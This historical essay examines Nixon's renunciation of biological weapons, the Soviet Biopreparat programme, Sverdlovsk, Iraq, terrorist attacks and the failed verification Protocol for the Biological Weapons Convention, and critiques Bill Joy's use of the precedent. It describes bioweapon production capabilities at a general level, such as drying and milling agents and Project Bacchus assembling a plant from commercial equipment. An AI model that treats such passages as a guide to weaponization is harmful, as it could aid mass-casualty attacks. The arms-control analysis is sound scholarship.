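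The memorandum allowed a broad range of defensive research. It gives immunisation and safety measures as examples, and also lets researchers study "those offensive aspects" of biological agents that they need to understand to plan defences. This is sensible, because someone designing a gas mask filter has to know how fine a mist an enemy could produce, and the surest way to find out is to try to produce one. But such work is dual use. Kissinger's group had asked for a clearer line between offensive and defensive research, and the memorandum distinguished them by their purpose. The Nixon Foundation's claim that Nixon announced an end to all research is wrong.

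Officials continued to manage biological research as a military programme. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970) covered the past year's biological and toxin research and the plans for the next. According to Wampler, officials also had to decide how much of the defensive work to keep secret, and Kissinger's staff worried early on about getting detailed information on the classified part.

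In 1975 a Senate investigation found that the Central Intelligence Agency had also kept some agents and toxins against Nixon's orders, including 100 grams of anthrax and some smallpox virus. The store was tiny compared with the Army's former stocks and would fit in a cupboard, which shows how easily an agency can keep a biological arsenal after the president has ordered its destruction.

### The reasons in the documents

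Officials doubted that biological weapons were useful. Kissinger's notes for 30 October describe retaliation and deterrence with them as "doubtful at best", and the effectiveness and controllability of both the lethal and the disabling kinds as questionable. Diseases take days to cause symptoms, which made biological weapons a poor response to a sudden attack, and the United States had nuclear weapons for that purpose. William Safire, a speechwriter for Nixon, later recalled that when he asked about deterrence, Nixon replied, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em."

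In his Issues in Science and Technology review, Tucker called Nixon's public reasons "demonstrably false". He argued that the field trials had shown the agents behaved fairly predictably, and that none of the microbes in the arsenal could have started a global epidemic because none spread from person to person. He thought Nixon was sending other countries a misleading message that these weapons were not worth having.

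He is right about the epidemics, but the doubts about military usefulness in Kissinger's notes look sincere, because the notes were top secret and so unlikely to have been written to mislead foreign governments. The doubts are also compatible with the trials, which showed that a cloud of bacteria could infect monkeys many miles away over open sea. A general would still have needed the right wind, and enemy soldiers could have kept fighting until they fell ill.

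Mauroni, who directed an Air Force centre on unconventional weapons, disagrees with the whole approach. He argues that chemical and biological weapons gave commanders an option between conventional and nuclear war and helped American forces that expected to face larger armies. He thinks it naive to believe a world without them would be safer. His argument is stronger for nerve gas, which acts within minutes, than for germs, and the Nixon administration kept its nerve gas.

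One reason was to protect the chemical arsenal. In the summer of 1969 Laird told his staff to stop using the abbreviation CBW, for chemical and biological warfare, because it combined two separate programmes. The first decision in the November memorandum was to end the government's use of the term. In December Laird sent the other departments a longer explanation of why the difference mattered. As long as the public thought of germs and gas as one thing, revulsion against germs would also count against gas. Giving up biological weapons allowed the Pentagon to defend the chemical weapons it valued more, and Tucker thinks Nixon wanted to keep the option of modernising them.

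The same calculation applied to Vietnam, where the military wanted to keep using tear gas and herbicides. Under the memorandum, the administration would send the Geneva Protocol to the Senate, but with a statement that the Protocol did not forbid using either of them in war. Charles Yost, the American ambassador to the United Nations, had warned Kissinger that his delegation would be in considerable difficulty if the United States still had no position on these weapons. The announcement gave the delegation something popular to talk about. Nixon also enjoyed the credit, and the next day he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could never have achieved it because he lacked the confidence of the public and of world leaders. Nixon thought this would give the liberals on his staff something to think about.

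Neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentioned the decision in his memoirs, so historians have had to reconstruct their motives from documents and other people's recollections. Tucker (2002), in *A Farewell to Germs*, traced how the administration reached its decisions on both biological and toxin weapons. Tucker and Mahan conclude that Nixon treated the matter as a military and political calculation, not a moral issue. The documents support them, showing that Nixon's advisers told him he could give up weapons of little use, keep the ones his generals wanted, answer his critics and support a British treaty. Hardly anyone in the government argued strongly against giving up biological weapons.

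### Where Joy's explanation came from

Joy's only source for his explanation is a talk Meselson gave at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in January 1999, which he cites in the twelfth note to his essay. Meselson gave two reasons for the renunciation. The American programme had shown that biological weapons could kill people, livestock and crops over large areas. It was also developing a technology that was "by no means easy to create" but relatively easy for other countries to copy, so many states might soon be able to cause destruction that only a few major powers could otherwise match. The programme therefore risked "creating additional threats to ourselves with no compensating benefit".

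Joy's two paragraphs closely follow Meselson's account. Like Meselson, he writes that the weapons took enormous effort to create but were easy to duplicate, and concludes that Americans would be creating additional threats to themselves. He makes one important change. Meselson was worried about "a large number of states", while Joy wrote that the weapons could fall into the hands of rogue nations or terrorist groups. Earlier in the talk, Meselson had said that the future of biological weapons was likely to depend less on lone misanthropes, cults or even rogue governments than on the policies of the world's leading states. Joy altered the precedent to fit his essay, which is mostly about lone misanthropes.

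Meselson told Statecraft that his argument came to him in 1963, when he was a summer consultant to the government's new arms control agency. On a visit to Fort Detrick, he asked a colonel why the Army was making anthrax, and the colonel answered that it would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was the best possible reason to stop, because a rich country with a large nuclear arsenal benefits when weapons of mass destruction are expensive, and the United States was spending money to make them cheap.

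It is much less clear that the argument persuaded the people who made the decision. Meselson said in a 1999 talk that "it was realized" that others could copy the technology, but not who realised it. The idea does not appear in Kissinger's October notes, which go through the case for each choice, and the November memorandum gives no reasons. Wampler says that Meselson's studies for Kissinger demonstrated the weapons' "high risk and limited utility". The risk may have included copying, but only the limited utility clearly appears in Kissinger's notes. Tucker considered it plausible that American planners feared a "poor man's atomic bomb" in the hands of hostile poorer countries, but he presented this as a suggestion, not as something the planners had written down.

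Meselson's own story about the toxins also counts against his explanation. He had both a technical and a political argument for giving up toxins, and according to Kissinger, only the political one reached Nixon.

The fear that others would copy the weapons was probably one of several reasons for the decision, and a minor one for Nixon himself. It may still have been a good reason to give them up. But Joy cited the case as evidence that a government will give up a powerful technology once it understands that others can copy it, whereas the documents show a government giving up a weapon it thought it could do without.

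### "Without preconditions"

Joy wrote that the United States had abandoned biological weapons "without preconditions", and Meselson's phrase was "without prior conditions". Both describe the diplomacy accurately. Nixon could have waited until the Soviet Union signed the British treaty, or asked for inspections first. The lack of conditions was important because it avoided the kind of quarrel over stages that had divided the Americans and the Soviets in 1946. The only provision about other countries in the November memorandum was that the CIA should keep watching what they were doing.

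Nixon could give up biological weapons because the United States still had a large nuclear arsenal. He did not make such an arsenal a condition for anyone else, but his officials' reasoning depended on it. A country without nuclear weapons would have faced a different choice, and nothing suggests that Nixon would have given up biological weapons if they had been his main deterrent.

Nixon's decision also did not immediately remove the option of having biological weapons, although Meselson said in his talk that the United States had renounced "even the option". In October, Kissinger's notes had listed the option as an advantage of the plan, because with a research programme and the Pine Bluff plant "in readiness" the country could move quickly to produce agents for offensive use. Meselson's description became true over the next few years, as the Army destroyed its stocks and the government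 dismantled the weapons plants or converted them to peaceful work. Another president could still have reversed the decision with another memorandum until 1975, when the Biological Weapons Convention took effect and made the promise legally binding.

Joy's word "development" is also a problem because, if the danger lies in doing the hard work of invention that others can then copy, the time to stop was 1942. By 1969 American scientists had spent 27 years learning which agents survive in the air, how to dry them and how to spread them from a low-flying aircraft. Nixon's decision prevented further improvements to the weapons, which Meselson rightly said would have made things worse. But it left the knowledge in the Army's files and in the memories of people who had worked at Fort Detrick, some of whom went on to do defensive research there.

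Nixon had asked for nothing in return, so no other government had promised him anything. Officials of the Soviet programme later said they had believed his announcement was a hoax.

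## Did other countries follow the American example?

America's main allies needed little persuading. Britain had already given up its offensive programme in the 1950s, and France banned biological weapons by law in June 1972. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) in April 1972 but then greatly enlarged its programme. Joy's two paragraphs on the American decision do not mention this, although he relied on a talk in which Meselson said that the Soviet Union had not abided by the treaty.

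### The Soviet programme after 1972

The Soviet military had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. By 1970 Soviet biology lagged far behind the West's, partly because Stalin had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a molecular biologist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, persuaded the leadership that the new genetic methods could produce better weapons. By 1974 the government had created Biopreparat, an agency that officially developed vaccines and medicines. It made some medical products, but its secret purpose was to turn bacteria and viruses into weapons and to keep factories ready to produce them in a war. One project was a strain of plague that antibiotics could not kill.

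Most of what outsiders know about Biopreparat comes from scientists who worked for it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, its first deputy director, moved to the United States in 1992. In his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) he put Biopreparat's staff at more than 30,000 and the whole programme, including the army's laboratories, at about 60,000. Outsiders cannot check these figures against Soviet records, and some specialists doubt Alibek's more dramatic claims, but even a third of his figure for Biopreparat would be nearly three times the staff of Fort Detrick at the end of the Second World War. Alibek, Pasechnik and Igor Domaradskij, who led some of the genetic work, agree about the agency's purpose.

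In the early 1980s the Soviet government built a plant for anthrax bombs at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. According to Meselson, it had ten 20,000-litre fermentors, equipment to dry the bacteria and mill them into a fine powder, machines to fill the bombs, and underground rooms to store them. Its former director said that the plant did many test runs but never built up a stockpile. Meselson had no doubt that it was meant to start production quickly if ordered. Building such a plant broke the BWC even if it never held a finished bomb. The Indiana factory of 1944 had more than four times the fermentor capacity, but the United States built it in wartime and before any treaty forbade it.

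### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Ekaterinburg, began dying of anthrax. Doctors took six days to recognise the outbreak and nine to confirm the diagnosis, according to Harvard Magazine, which puts the deaths at more than 60. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a military laboratory in the city and said so publicly in 1980, but they could not prove it.

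People who eat meat infected with anthrax usually develop the disease in the gut, while those who breathe in spores develop it in the chest. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples and notes from their autopsies after the KGB took the hospital records. The samples showed that the victims had inhaled the spores.

In 1992 Meselson took a team to the city. Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist and his wife, interviewed the victims' families to find out where each victim had been during the day in early April. On a map, most of these places fell in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running south from the military laboratory to the edge of the city. Weather records showed that the wind had blown along that strip on Monday 2 April. Sheep had died in villages on the same line, as far as 50 kilometres away. Bad meat could not have produced this pattern.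 The team published its findings in Science in 1994 and estimated that less than a gram of spores had escaped.

Meselson himself had thought the Soviet explanation plausible in the 1980s, so his change of mind makes the finding more credible. How the spores got out is less certain. Alibek heard from colleagues that workers had removed a clogged filter from a drying machine and that the next shift had started the machine without a new one.

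### What Russia admitted

On 11 April 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin confirmed that the Soviet Union had run an offensive biological weapons programme. The following month he told a newspaper that military work had caused the outbreak at Sverdlovsk. Russia also sent the United Nations a declaration of its past activities, as the parties to the BWC had agreed to do. In it, Russia said the military had worked on mass-producing and spreading biological agents at Sverdlovsk and two other sites from the mid-1960s until 1975.

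Russia was admitting only to work done before the treaty took effect in 1975, when it was still legal. That account is hard to reconcile with an escape of anthrax in 1979. The Russian general in charge of biological defence also contradicted it in 1998, telling a Moscow newspaper that tests on an island in the Aral Sea in the 1970s and 1980s had directly violated the treaty.

### Why Soviet officials suspected a hoax

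Soviet officials suspected that Nixon's announcement hid a secret programme because, Meselson explains, they knew how much the United States had spent on biological weapons and how far ahead it was in microbiology. They had some reason for suspicion, since Nixon had offered no inspections and had kept a partly secret defensive programme. The Senate's discovery of the CIA's forbidden store in 1975 gave them another. The Soviet government was also hiding its own weapons work behind a civilian agency, so its officials could easily imagine the Americans doing the same.

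American intelligence may have encouraged the mistake. Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat and CIA analyst, wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2000 that the FBI had used double agents to persuade Soviet military intelligence that the United States was secretly continuing its biological programme. If so, one part of the American government was undermining another's message. But no known Soviet document shows that the false reports influenced a decision, and the archives that might contain one are closed. Ovchinnikov's argument about genetics would have appealed to Soviet leaders whether or not they believed Nixon.

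The officials' testimony may also be self-serving, because people who spent their careers breaking a treaty have a reason to say they thought the other side was breaking it too. Even if they sincerely believed this, it would not show that they would have stopped if they had trusted the Americans.

The lack of preconditions that Joy admired let Nixon act quickly, but it also gave Soviet officials no way to find out whether he meant it.

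### Iraq and South Africa

Iraq signed the BWC in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, after its defeat in the Gulf War. It began a serious biological weapons programme in the mid-1980s, during its war with Iran. In 1995 Iraq told United Nations inspectors that it had made about 19,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,500 litres of anthrax, and had filled bombs and missile warheads with them. Some of its anthrax strains came by post from the American Type Culture Collection, a non-profit supplier of microbes to laboratories, with the approval of the US government. Iraq did not use the weapons in 1991, and Meselson thought nobody could know under what circumstances it would have used them.

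South Africa had been a party to the BWC since 1975. In 1981 its military started Project Coast, a secret chemical and biological programme under Wouter Basson, a cardiologist. In 1998 witnesses told the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission that the programme's scientists had prepared cigarettes contaminated with anthrax and sugar containing salmonella to kill opponents of apartheid. The government shut the project down in the early 1990s.

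South Africa also had nuclear weapons in the 1980s. Nixon had reasoned that a country with a nuclear deterrent did not need biological weapons, but the South African security services wanted a way to murder individuals without leaving evidence, not a deterrent. The American example gave neither them nor Saddam Hussein a reason to stop.

### Attacks by groups and individuals

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the most obvious test of Joy's fear of small groups, because it had plenty of money and trained scientists, and wanted to kill large numbers of people. In 1990 its members drove around Tokyo spraying what they believed was botulinum toxin, and nobody fell ill. In the summer of 1993 they sprayed anthrax from the roof of their Tokyo building for several days, and neighbours complained of the smell. Genetic tests later showed that the cult had used an animal vaccine strain, which cannot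 cause serious disease.

After these failures Aum turned to sarin, a nerve gas, and killed about 20 people in two attacks in 1994 and 1995. The failed biological attacks support Meselson's view that biological weapons are hard to make. They are weaker evidence that this will remain true, since the cult's main mistake with anthrax was its choice of strain, and a better microbiologist might have avoided it.

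A cruder attack had already succeeded in the United States. In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh put salmonella on restaurant salad bars in Oregon to keep voters away from a local election. They made 751 people ill but killed nobody.

In September and October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The spores were dry, pure and of the Ames strain, which American defence laboratories used to test vaccines. The FBI at first suspected Steven Hatfill, a former Army scientist, and the government later settled with him for $5.8 million. In 2008 the FBI concluded that the attacker was Bruce Ivins, a vaccine researcher at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick. He killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial.

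The evidence that the spores came from an American defence laboratory is stronger than the evidence against Ivins. Investigators found four distinctive mutations in the letter spores and looked for them in a collection of Ames samples from laboratories in the United States and abroad. Of more than 900 samples that gave clear results, eight had all four mutations, and the FBI traced all eight to a single flask in Ivins's care. More than 100 people could have had access to the flask or material taken from it, so the FBI relied on other evidence to single him out, including his unusual night hours in the laboratory before the mailings.

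In 2011 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences reviewed the laboratory work. It found that the genetic evidence supported a link with the flask but did not prove one, partly because the same mutations might have arisen separately in another culture. The panel concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. It did not assess the rest of the FBI's case. The spores probably came from a defence laboratory, and Ivins is the most likely sender, although that is less certain.

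If the FBI is right, the deadliest biological attack in American history used material from research that Nixon had allowed to continue. Researchers kept a flask of anthrax spores to test vaccines, which was legal under the BWC. Nixon's renunciation eliminated the Army's biological arsenal, but it could not eliminate the risk that an employee of a defensive programme would misuse its material.

### The compliance record today

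In its findings for 2024, the U.S. State Department (2025) judged two parties to the Biological Weapons Convention to be in violation and had concerns about two more.

| Country | Joined the BWC | American finding | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1975 | In violation, with an offensive programme | It absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it, and is modernising a former weapons institute |
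| North Korea | 1987 | In violation, with an offensive programme | It has a national programme and can produce biological agents for military use |
| China | 1984 | Concern | Its military institutions study toxins, and it has not shown that it eliminated an earlier weapons programme |
| Iran | 1973 | Concern | Institutions linked to its military do research that could serve weapons, and its declarations are rare and incomplete |

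The U.S. State Department says that Russia's annual declarations since 1992 have been incomplete and misleading, that its main military laboratories remain closed to outsiders, and that disclosing information about the old programme is a crime there. These are good reasons for suspicion, but they do not show what scientists are doing inside the laboratories. The published finding that Russia can make and use biological weapons rests on intelligence that readers cannot examine.

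American accusations have a mixed record. The United States was right about Sverdlovsk. In 1981 it accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal toxins for attacks in Laos and Cambodia, but Meselson, who investigated the charge, considers it illusory. In 2003 it told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making germs, which was false.

Since 2022, Russia has also alleged that the United States paid for weapons research in Ukrainian laboratories, which Ukraine denies. The United Nations said in March of that year that it had no evidence of a violation, and in November the Security Council rejected a Russian resolution to investigate, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Russia received no answers from the US and Ukraine on biolaboratories*. Kommersant also reports that in June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the departing US director of national intelligence, released material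 on about 40 American laboratories in Ukraine that had studied pathogens. The treaty allows research on pathogens, so the number of laboratories does not show whether anyone violated it.

### What the renunciation achieved

The most certain achievement was in the United States, which destroyed its whole biological weapons stockpile within three years, as Tucker noted in Issues in Science and Technology. Nobody has produced good evidence that the Army rebuilt it.

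Nixon's decision also helped to bring about the BWC. The idea was Britain's, but the United States could hardly have asked others to give up weapons it was still making. In 1971 the Soviet Union dropped its demand that one treaty cover both chemical and biological weapons, and the two governments soon agreed on a text. SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*, a survey of 2025 by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, counts 190 parties after Comoros and Kiribati joined that year. (China's foreign ministry counts 189.)

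Treaty membership is a poor measure of compliance, since all four countries in the table are members. In 1989, 17 years after the treaty opened for signature, CIA director William Webster told Congress that at least ten countries were working on biological weapons. Some of those governments may have abandoned the work since, but intelligence agencies do not count programmes consistently enough to show a trend.

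Meselson put more weight on how rarely anyone has used biological weapons. Speaking in 1999, he could find only one case in war, the Japanese army's attacks in Manchuria, although the technology had existed for decades. He credited a long-standing norm that decent governments do not use disease as a weapon. He thought the norm restrains most governments directly and deters the rest, because a country that broke it would give others a widely accepted reason for drastic reprisals. He thought Iraq would have faced such reprisals if it had used its weapons in 1991.

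There is good evidence for a norm against using biological weapons, but most of it cannot be credited to Nixon. The Geneva Protocol was already 44 years old when he acted in 1969, and neither superpower is known to have used biological weapons in war between 1945 and then, though both had programmes. Governments also had practical reasons for restraint, including fear of nuclear retaliation and doubts about controlling a disease near their own troops. Because these reasons would also have discouraged use, historians cannot say how much the norm contributed.

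The renunciation and the treaty probably made the norm harder to abandon. Because the Soviet Union had to hide Biopreparat, it could not train its whole army to use the program's weapons or openly threaten anyone with them, so they had little value as a deterrent. But Soviet scientists still improved the weapons, and the secrecy helped hide their work from foreign governments for more than 15 years.

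Nobody knows whether the Soviet programme would have been larger or smaller without Nixon's decision. A continuing American programme might have given Soviet generals a stronger case for money, but they got a great deal anyway. The American programme would also have produced new methods for others to steal or copy, which was Meselson's reason for stopping, though nobody knows how many weapons Americans would have invented after 1969. Soviet scientists did invent new weapons, and when their programme lost its funding in the 1990s, the American government paid many of them to do civilian research so that they would not sell what they knew to Iran or North Korea.

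## Did the Biological Weapons Convention have a verification system to copy?

Joy wanted to enforce relinquishment with a verification regime similar to the one for biological weapons, but no such regime existed in 2000, and none exists now. Governments had been negotiating one for five years when he wrote, and the talks collapsed in 2001. The Soviet government could hide Biopreparat for more than 15 years partly because the Biological Weapons Convention gave other countries no right to look for it.

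The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) offered little to copy, as Joy could have learned from the 1999 talk he relied on for his account of the American renunciation. Meselson said in that talk that the BWC had "no organization, no budget, no inspection provisions, and no sanctions".

### What the treaty contains

Under Article I, each party promises never to develop, make or keep germs or toxins unless their kind and amount suit a peaceful purpose, such as preventing or protecting against disease. This rule is called the general purpose criterion. Each party also gives up weapons and equipment designed to deliver germs or toxins. Richard Guthrie explains in *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) that the negotiators chose not to list forbidden germs, so the ban covers even those that nobody has discovered yet.

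The general purpose criterion keeps the treaty up to date but makes violations harder to recognise. If the treaty listed the banned germs, an inspector would only have to identify the germ in a flask. Under Article I, the inspector would have to decide whether the owner has a good reason to keep it, and whether the amount is more than that reason requires.

Article I does not mention research. Britain's first draft, in 1969, would have banned research aimed at making biological weapons, but the final text's ban begins at development, and governments have never agreed where research ends and development begins. Even a perfect verification system would therefore not have checked the pursuit of knowledge, which Joy most wanted to limit.

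One option for a country that suspects another of cheating is to ask for consultations under Article V. Cuba did this in 1997, accusing the United States of spraying crop-eating insects over the island from an aircraft. The parties met in Geneva and heard both sides, and the chairman reported that they could not reach a definite conclusion because the question was technically complex and too much time had passed.

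The other option, under Article VI, is to complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate. Any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation, including one of itself. Tucker called this procedure "a political nonstarter" in *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2002). No government used it until 2022, when Russia complained about laboratories in Ukraine.

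### Why the negotiators left out inspections

In the late 1960s, talks on banning chemical and biological weapons together had stalled, largely because of disagreements about verification. Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first. In 1968 it told the disarmament conference in Geneva that verification in the usual sense was not possible for germs, because medicine needs the same organisms and people can grow them quickly in makeshift facilities. Britain thought an unverifiable ban was still better than no ban.

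Britain's 1969 draft contained a modest substitute for inspections. If a country complained that someone had used biological weapons against it, the UN Secretary-General would investigate. The Soviet government, which regarded foreign inspectors on its territory as spies, wanted all complaints to go to the Security Council, where it had a veto. The common text that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on in August 1971 left out the Secretary-General's role.

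Nixon could have insisted on more verification, but Tucker and Mahan point out that the unilateral renunciation had reduced the American incentive to demand it. The United States had decided it could do without such weapons, so Soviet cheating seemed to matter less. The country had also given up its main bargaining chip. Governments usually offer to give up a weapon in return for the right to check that a rival has done the same, but Nixon had given up his two years earlier. He also thought little of the treaty, and the White House recording system captured him calling it silly in April 1972, the month it opened for signature.

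If the United States had insisted on verification in 1971, there would probably have been no treaty. The Soviet Union had refused on-site inspections in talks on nuclear tests, and did not give foreign inspectors a right to inspect on its soil until the late 1980s.

### Why germs are hard to inspect

Nuclear inspectors can check for missing material by weight. The International Atomic Energy Agency assumes that a country needs about eight kilograms of plutonium for a bomb, and it tries to detect the loss of that much. No comparable figure exists for bacteria, because a population that doubles every half hour grows a millionfold in ten hours if its food lasts. A government can therefore destroy its stockpile before inspectors arrive, keep one vial in a hospital freezer, and regrow the stockpile later.

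The equipment is dual use too. Companies that make bacterial pesticides dry and mill their product into a fine powder, as a weapons plant would. In 1999 and 2000 the US Defense Department ran Project Bacchus to test how easily someone could build a weapons plant from such equipment. A small team bought everything it needed on the open market for about $1.6 million, set up a plant in the Nevada desert and made roughly a kilogram of harmless bacteria similar to those that cause anthrax.

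Iraq is the best evidence of what inspectors can and cannot do. After the Gulf War, UN inspectors had the right to go anywhere in the country at any time, which no government would accept in an ordinary treaty. In 1991 Iraq told them that it had done only defensive research. They visited Al Hakam, an isolated desert factory that was Iraq's main plant for making anthrax and botulinum toxin, but could not disprove Iraq's claim that it made animal feed.

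The inspectors eventually found evidence against Iraq in suppliers' records, which showed that in 1988 it had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, used to grow bacteria in laboratories. Its hospitals needed less than 200 kilograms a year, and about 17 tonnes were missing. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents. The following month, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, it admitted that it had put them into weapons. The inspectors blew up the Al Hakam plant in 1996.

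So inspection can work, and auditing may reveal more than looking at tanks. But the inspection took four years in a defeated country under sanctions, and the imports were enormous. A smaller programme with local supplies would have left much less evidence.

### Declarations

The parties to the BWC review it about every five years. At the 1986 and 1991 conferences, they tried to make up for the lack of inspections with *confidence-building measures*, annual forms on which each government reports its vaccine plants, defensive research, past weapons work and any unusual outbreaks of disease. The forms were meant to reduce suspicion and let other countries ask about anything odd.

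Governments are politically but not legally bound to submit the forms. According to Issues in Science and Technology, only 70 of the 139 parties submitted any between 1987 and 1995, and only 11 did so every year. Annual participation has since improved, but only to around half of the parties in recent years.

Even a full set of forms would not amount to verification, because no one has the authority to check them. The US State Department considers Russia's forms incomplete and misleading. A government that lies on its form can gain the same small amount of trust as one that fills it in honestly.

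### Expert studies and visits

In 1991 the parties also asked government experts to study verification from a purely scientific and technical standpoint. The group, known as VEREX, met in 1992 and 1993 and examined 21 possible methods. Some could be carried out from outside the country being checked, such as reading its scientific journals or photographing its buildings from satellites. Interviewing staff, auditing records, taking samples and other methods took place on site. For each method, the experts considered whether it could distinguish forbidden work from permitted work, how many people it would need, and whether it would expose trade secrets.

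Every method had a weakness. A satellite photograph may show a large building with good ventilation, but not whether the people inside are making vaccine. A sample from a fermentor can identify the strain, but the strain may be a company's most valuable product, and the inspectors would leave with it. VEREX concluded that no single method would be enough, but that combining declarations with on-site inspections could increase confidence in the treaty and deter violations. The experts did not claim that inspectors would catch a determined cheat.

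Several governments then held practice inspections at willing sites. Britain used its own research and pharmaceutical sites, and Canada and the Netherlands ran a joint inspection at a vaccine plant. The governments generally reported that companies could protect their secrets through *managed access*, under which the host may cover equipment or refuse a sample but must answer the inspectors' question some other way. The trials were useful tests of procedure, but they could not show whether an inspector would recognise a weapons plant, because none of the hosts had one.

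The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union made visits with more at stake. The two Western governments had learned about Biopreparat through Pasechnik's defection, and in January 1991 a joint team visited four of its institutes. The hosts had cleaned up beforehand, but the visitors still saw a test chamber near Moscow that looked suited to weapons work. A scientist in Siberia also let slip that his institute was working on smallpox, which only two laboratories in the world had permission to keep. Soviet officials denied that any of this work was military.

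That December, Alibek joined the Soviet team that toured former American weapons sites on the return visit, including Pine Bluff and Dugway. He wrote in his memoir that what he saw convinced him the Americans had ended their weapons program, but that the officials who drafted the team's report insisted they had not. If his account is right, the visitors learned the truth and their government ignored it.

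In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed on reciprocal visits, first to civilian sites and later to military ones. Over the next two years Western teams visited Russian institutes, and Russian teams visited American and British sites. The Russians chose to visit the old anthrax factory near Terre Haute, Indiana, where the drug company Pfizer had been making antibiotics for decades. The visit did not end Russian suspicions of the plant, and it left American drug companies more wary of inspectors. The visits to military laboratories never happened. By 1999, according to Meselson, the talks about them were on hold, and the main Russian military sites were still closed to foreigners.

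### What Joy could have meant in April 2000

In September 1994 the parties to the BWC set up the Ad Hoc Group, open to all of them, to negotiate a legally binding agreement on compliance, which became known as the BWC Protocol. The group first met in 1995 and began working on a text in 1997. By the time Joy wrote, the draft was hundreds of pages long, with the disputed passages in square brackets.

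In the same talk in which he listed what the BWC lacked, Meselson said there was broad agreement in these negotiations that the Protocol should include compulsory declarations and on-site measures, with a permanent organisation to run them. Britain and some other European countries wanted procedures as strict as those of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), whose inspectors had been working since 1997. The United States argued for weaker ones.

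Meselson also argued that even imperfect inspections would be worth having. They would help honest governments comply when their own officials were tempted to test the limits, and a government that meant to cheat would have to worry about exposure. If an international body exposed a violation, other countries would find it harder to ignore. He probably had the long dispute over Sverdlovsk in mind.

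When Joy wrote of a regime "similar to that for biological weapons", he probably meant this unfinished work. Elsewhere in the essay he says that, fortunately, people had already done much relevant work on verification for the BWC and other treaties. That was true by April 2000. VEREX had reported, governments had held trial visits, and diplomats were negotiating a draft. He may also have confused the biological and chemical weapons treaties, since Meselson discussed them together and only the chemical one had inspectors. Either way, a reader of Wired would have assumed that a working system for biological weapons already existed and only needed expanding.

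Even a finished Protocol would have been a poor fit for Joy's purposes, because it was an agreement between governments about what governments were doing, and he was mainly worried about individuals and small groups. Article IV of the BWC requires each party to prohibit biological weapons within its own territory, but its wording is vague. Tucker wrote in 2002 that few of the 144 members had passed laws with criminal penalties, and the United States itself had not done so until 1989. Meselson favoured a separate treaty that would make it an international crime for anyone, including a head of state, to help develop or use biological or chemical weapons, and would let any participating country prosecute or extradite a suspect it found. This comes closer to Joy's problem than the Protocol does, but it would rely on punishment after the event, which may not deter someone planning to start an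 epidemic.

### The Protocol and its rejection

In the spring of 2001, the Ad Hoc Group's chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, replaced the disputed passages with his own compromise, which contained four main measures.

| Measure | How it would have worked | What it could have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Governments would have had to report the defence and biotechnology sites that someone could most easily turn to making weapons | Any site a government left off the list |
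| Consultations | Others could have asked about a declaration and perhaps visited the site | Anything the host explained away |
| Transparency visits | Inspectors would have visited declared sites, chosen at random, to check that the declarations were accurate | Every undeclared site |
| Investigations | Inspectors would have gone at short notice to suspect sites, declared or not, or to places where someone had allegedly used biological weapons | Sites that no one suspected |

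Most delegations were willing to go on negotiating from Tóth's text. But the new Bush administration reviewed it and found 37 serious problems. On 25 July 2001 the United States said the draft could not be fixed and withdrew from the negotiations. Other countries briefly considered finishing the draft without the United States but decided against it.

American officials argued first that the Protocol would not catch violators and would make other countries feel safer than they were. Iraq gives some support to this argument, since inspectors with unlimited access needed four years to expose Al Hakam, and inspectors limited to visits arranged in advance might never have done so. But the Protocol's supporters did not expect it to catch everyone. A government that wanted a weapons programme would have had to hide it from random visits and keep its paperwork consistent for years, which would have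 made the programme slower, smaller and riskier. It is hard to say how much that would have achieved, because no one has tried such a system on a cheating government that had not just lost a war.

The Bush administration's second argument was that the Protocol would place undue burdens on American drug and biotechnology companies. Donald Mahley, who led the American delegation, added that it would put confidential business information at risk. An inspector looking for weapons would want to know which strain a company uses and what temperature and nutrients make it grow best, and these might be trade secrets. Other delegations replied that the draft struck a reasonable balance, and the practice inspections with managed access support their view somewhat. The companies had the stronger political position because they would bear the burden of inspections, while the benefit would be spread across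 the world.

Joy anticipated this objection, but the stronger legal protection he suggested would probably not have helped much. A patent protects a published invention, but the companies feared that a rival might quietly learn their unpublished secrets from an inspector.

American officials also wanted to keep the government's own secrets from foreign inspectors, although Joy had held up the United States as an example of renunciation. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that Project Bacchus was one of several secret biodefence projects. In another, the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, and the Pentagon was planning to recreate a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had modified, to see whether the American vaccine still worked against it. The government considered the projects defensive and therefore lawful. But it had not mentioned them in its annual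 declarations, and under the Protocol it would have had to explain to inspectors why it was building bomblets.

The anthrax letters that autumn did not change the administration's mind. In November, John Bolton, the under secretary of state for arms control, told the BWC's review conference that the Protocol was "dead" and "not going to be resurrected". He accused Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Syria and Sudan of violating the ban, although Sudan had never signed the treaty and Syria had not ratified it.

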